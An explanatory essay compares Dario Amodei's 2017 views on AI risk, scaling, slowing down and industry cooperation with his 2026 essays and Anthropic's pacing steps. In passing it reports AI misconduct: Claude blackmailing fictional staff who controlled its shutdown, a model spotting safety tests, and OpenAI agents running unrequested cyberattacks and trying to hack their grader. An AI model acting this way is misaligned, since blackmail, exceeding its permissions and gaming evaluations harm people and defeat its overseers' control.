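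The experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. Rahtz had learned how much results can vary between runs when his working setup failed two times in three. Reproducing a paper by hand is still a good way to learn this.

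The 2017 test is now nearly obsolete as a predictor of who will get a job, unless an employer still makes applicants code without AI. People can still use it to find out whether they can tolerate weeks of ambiguous results, which AI coders haven't eliminated. A better test today would give people the same role as the experts in *TasteVal*. They would choose the experiments, have an AI write the code, and see whether their conclusions hold up when someone repeats the experiments. An even better test would have them choose the problem first.

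### Should people worried about AI work at a leading AI company?

Amodei encouraged listeners to apply to OpenAI and DeepMind. 80,000 Hours has since become more careful about such advice, and its 2018 guide now includes a warning that working at a leading AI laboratory "might cause harm" and a link to a discussion of whether it is still worth doing. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Ben Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, also describes working at these companies as involving tradeoffs.

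Karnofsky argued in his 2025 interview that a company at the frontier can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy, try out policies that governments might later require, and find out what the most advanced systems can do. If it attracts good staff by behaving responsibly, its competitors also have a reason to improve. He compared this with Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals, where campaigners got much further by asking companies to buy cage-free eggs than by seeking new laws. The companies agreed because the change was cheap, and they kept perhaps half or more of their pledges. He accepted that this approach improves a bad situation without fixing it, and that getting the risk from AI really low would take government policy.

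The critics he was answering think Anthropic's efforts to stay at the frontier push everyone to go faster, which may cancel out some or all of the good its safety research does. Some also think it is wrong in itself to help build the technology. They believe the companies are in a race that all of them would like to slow down, so anyone who joins in adds to the problem.

Karnofsky replied that many of the people building AI don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and that they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. If everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly and the remaining developers to be less careful. This is a good answer to the claim that everyone secretly wants to stop, but a weaker one to the claim about speed, since he agreed that progress would slow somewhat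 and that, other things equal, he would like it to. The remaining disagreement is about how much a safety-minded company speeds up the race and how much safer it makes the result. He offered judgement on both but no measurements. He also has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, its co-founder and president.

Whether to join one of these companies depends a lot on the job. In 2018 Wiblin asked Ziegler and Olsson whether it was useful for people worried about safety to do other work there. Ziegler thought it helped to have such people around, but that working directly on safety was significantly more valuable. Olsson was blunter, saying that "abstractly caring about something is not an impact plan". The case for joining is therefore much stronger for someone with a particular safety project than for someone who would mostly make the models more capable and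 hope to be a good influence. Karnofsky thinks groups outside the companies can do just as much good, so people who side with the critics can still work on AI safety.

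## How did Amodei see AI's dangers and the race to build it, and what changed at Anthropic?

Amodei's views on what could go wrong with AI have changed much less than his views on what to do about it. In 2017 he treated the speed of AI progress as outside his control. In September 2026, as head of one of the companies that set that speed, he wrote that they all had to slow down.

### How dangerous is AI?

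Amodei told Wiblin he saw no reason in principle why a powerful enough AGI couldn't destroy humanity if people had handled safety badly enough. He wanted people to take this seriously "at the very least as a tail risk", meaning an unlikely event with terrible results. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought destruction was the default outcome, or that avoiding it required solving some incredibly hard mathematical problem.

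He also worried about unreliability. Self-driving cars had been 99.9% safe for almost a decade, he said, but they needed to be 99.999% safe. By those rough figures, they had to fail a hundredth as often, and an AGI would face a much wider range of situations than a car. If it were running the stock market and didn't yet know how, it could quickly do harm that would take a long time to undo. Even a safe AGI might be used by the wrong people, such as a disturbed individual, or an organisation or state whose views were "not aligned with humanity".

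When Wiblin asked whether the risks were overblown, Amodei said there was "maybe" a better than even chance that it would become clear how to make AGI safe as people got closer to building it, but he still thought the precautions were right.

Amodei gave his best-known estimate of AI's danger eight years after the podcast, at a summit on 17 September 2025. An interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. He hated the term, but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* adds that he gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well".

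The two statements are about different things, so going from a tail risk to one in four doesn't necessarily mean Amodei's estimate rose. The tail risk was an AGI destroying humanity. "Really, really badly" has no fixed meaning, and TechRadar took it to include misuse and threats to the systems that societies depend on. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) sets the 25% beside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction, which makes Amodei look more worried than Hinton, though he may not be.

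His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), is better evidence. In it, he still denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He rejects the argument that a system trained on many different goals will learn that power helps with all of them, and will then seek power at people's expense. He thinks this argument tacitly assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. In practice, he writes, models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from the text they train on. He made the same objection to abstract talk of utility functions in 2017, and some research now supports it.

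In the essay, Amodei also defends a more moderate worry, that models develop strange behaviour for many reasons and some of it may be both persistent and destructive. This worry doesn't depend on one particular story of how disaster happens. He now has evidence for it that he lacked in 2017, when his main example of a misbehaving system was a boat going round in circles. In a laboratory experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell during some safety tests that it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

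His fear of misuse has grown more. In 2017 he worried about a "disturbed individual", and he now worries about a "disturbed loner" with a biological weapon. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while most people who would want to do it lack the skill. Amodei fears that AI will give them that skill. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He admits that most such people may lack the patience for a project that takes months, but he calls that "very flimsy protection".

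Amodei has also become more concerned about AI's effect on jobs. In 2017 he said his team thought a little about automation but left most of that work to the many other people doing it. He now predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

### What good will it do, and when?

In 2017 Amodei was sure that AGI would come, though he gave no date, and much less sure what would happen next. If someone built an AGI tomorrow and ran a hundred thousand copies, he thought the copies might scan everyone's brain into software and extend life indefinitely within days, or they might just be "more humans to talk to". Biology might be too complicated to solve quickly, and experiments on living things take time however clever the experimenter is. He also doubted that abundance would end war, since people had arguably solved their resource problems already and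 were still fighting.

Amodei greatly expanded the thought experiment in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He defined "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This definition assumes that machines will go far past the human level, which he had left open in 2017.

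His forecasts of the benefits have become bolder too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years and bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". He still accepts that the physical world can slow things down, but he now gives a timetable, whereas in 2017 he told Wiblin that nobody knew what they were talking about on this question.

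In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, though possibly much further. In February 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a 90% chance of reaching it within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars.

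### Did he already believe in scaling in 2017?

Amodei told Patel that he still had the same hypothesis as "all the way back in 2017", which he had set out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The hypothesis was that clever new techniques matter little and only a few things matter a lot. He recalled listing seven: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the numbers stable during training.

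The dates he gives don't fit together. He says that he wrote the document when GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, "had just come out", which was in June 2018. He also says that Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which makes a similar argument, followed a couple of years later. The essay appeared in March 2019, which would put the document in 2017. Then he says he first saw the scaling in 2019 and gave it even odds. The middle of 2018 is the most likely date, because people usually remember what was new at the time better than how many years passed between two events.

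The 2017 record only weakly supports his claim. He never mentioned language models to Wiblin, and he named reinforcement learning as the only method that came close to capturing what intelligent agents do. That doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which also covers reinforcement learning. But in Kaufman's notes from the same week, he treats it as an open question whether AGI needed "many new learning breakthroughs" or mostly more scaling. Someone already convinced that new techniques hardly matter would probably have leaned toward scaling. He may well have had the hunch in 2017, but calling it "the same hypothesis" makes it sound more settled than it was.

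### Should AI slow down?

Amodei told Wiblin that he wasn't trying to slow AI down and that, if anything, his work might speed it up a little. Considering safety alone, he thought more time was always good. But some of the hardest problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI, and in that case delay would only postpone the "crunch period".

A couple of years before the interview, Amodei had often argued for building AGI soon, while the world was fairly peaceful. After a year of political instability in the West, he no longer knew whether sooner or later was better. He wanted AGI to arrive under stable governments with intelligent and reasonable leaders. China came up only briefly, when Wiblin asked whether Amodei's list of research groups had missed anything there and he said not that he was aware of.

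China is now central to his thinking. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the best American ones, he wrote that export controls on chips had become "even more existentially important", a line ChinaTalk quoted when it interviewed him. Anthropic argues in a paper on the world of 2028 that democracies must lead in AI, and that they have a large advantage in computing power and should not waste it.

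Anthropic's own precautions at first focused more on safeguards than on speed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger protections as models become more dangerous. When tests in 2025 suggested that Claude Opus 4 might help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic released it with extra protections, including a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Anthropic released the next three models Amodei lists under the same protections.

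In January 2026, Amodei still called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. Eight months later he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and had tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

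Amodei defends his earlier opposition by saying that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This follows the logic of his 2017 answer. If useful safety work can only happen near the end, people should want extra time then, and he thinks they have now reached that point. But this defense poorly explains his opposition in January 2026, because by then he had already described models that blackmailed and deceived people, and had written that the loop of AI building AI had started. He also objected in January that rivals abroad wouldn't stop, and neither of his new reasons resolves that problem. Within a year, he changed his mind about whether slowing down was feasible.

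Amodei still opposes a halt, with one exception. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China.

Anthropic has taken some steps alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also try waiting 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to set that wait at 60 to 90 days initially.

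Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of these steps using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60–90 day wait would postpone it by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair way to judge how much ground Anthropic might lose by delaying, but a poor way to judge how much safer the delay makes the world.

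Lifland's group wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China. It expects solving the alignment problem to take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, his plan is reasonable, but neither side can show how long solving the problem will take.

### Can the companies cooperate?

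By 2017 Amodei had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and the joint paper on human preferences was partly meant to get OpenAI and DeepMind working together. He told Wiblin that if people at the big laboratories were friends, they would be less afraid and could work out their disagreements. He didn't know whether this would still work once there were many organisations, or once others saw how powerful AI was. He hoped it would, but said it was "not an easy thing". Wiblin's highlights describe OpenAI and DeepMind as cooperating "to ensure" that there is no race to deploy unsafe technology, which is more than Amodei promised.

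He also suggested that the builders of the first AGI could keep it from acting in the world and first ask it to analyse the situation they had created by building it. They could do this only if they had time to spare.

The friendships didn't prevent a split even within OpenAI. Amodei rose to vice president of research there and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. "We left at the end of 2020", he said at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He said the founders of Anthropic had reached two conclusions. The first was that scaling would work, and they generally felt that OpenAI's leaders agreed. The second was that a technology this important had to be built well, because the models were unpredictable and people could misuse them. Elsewhere he has said more bluntly that he couldn't trust the leadership. This is only one side's account of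 the split, and Amodei gave it years later as the head of a competitor.

His plans for cooperation now rely less on goodwill. The September essay proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, with access much like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. He writes that some of those agreements would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has started the first step on its own.

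Others want something similar. In a July 2026 letter cited by the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who lead competing companies, responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is a set of voluntary commitments that, according to Amodei, recommended steps like his across the industry.

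The hope Amodei expressed in 2017 has partly come true, though only after a series of alarming incidents and a president's involvement. The Accord is still voluntary, and the companies haven't stopped racing. Amodei now wants a law that would let the government block a dangerous model, even one that a company uses only internally. In 2025 he supported only transparency rules because, as he explained in a June 2026 essay, he thought laws written too early would add pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers.

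### Institutions and money

"I myself want to stay at OpenAI and work on safety," Amodei told Wiblin, and he meant to keep doing research until AGI arrived. He left about three and a half years later, but he still held the argument for being there. That argument, which he described as OpenAI's general view, was that safety researchers had to be at the forefront of AI, where they could also build safety into the final system.

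The case for founding Anthropic also includes influencing competitors, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

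Mowshowitz (2026) focuses on that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it draws competitors into both races. He thinks that is a bad deal if the "top" still isn't safe enough. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it believed AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that means giving something up, but says that at other times it doesn't.

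Money makes that promise harder to judge. In 2017 Amodei said he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI", which he expected to change the meaning of money and perhaps even people's desire for a larger share. Axios reported in September 2026 that a listing could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and the company went public in November. Amodei told Patel that its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing at the start of 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Shareholders who paid for that growth will expect it to continue, whatever Amodei thinks about pacing.

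Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Anthropic's staff have pledged shares worth billions, which the company has promised to match. If the founders keep their word, they will largely honour what he said in 2017, though they will still be very rich. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he also wrote that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the founders' pledge covers only their wealth.

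In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries about power. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Other critics have suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing. The 2017 interview is evidence against the idea that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares, since he was already warning about extinction and misuse while working for a nonprofit. But it doesn't address Karpf's objection to self-regulation. The outside evaluators and the law Amodei now proposes would address part of that objection, provided that someone other than the companies chooses the evaluators and writes the law.
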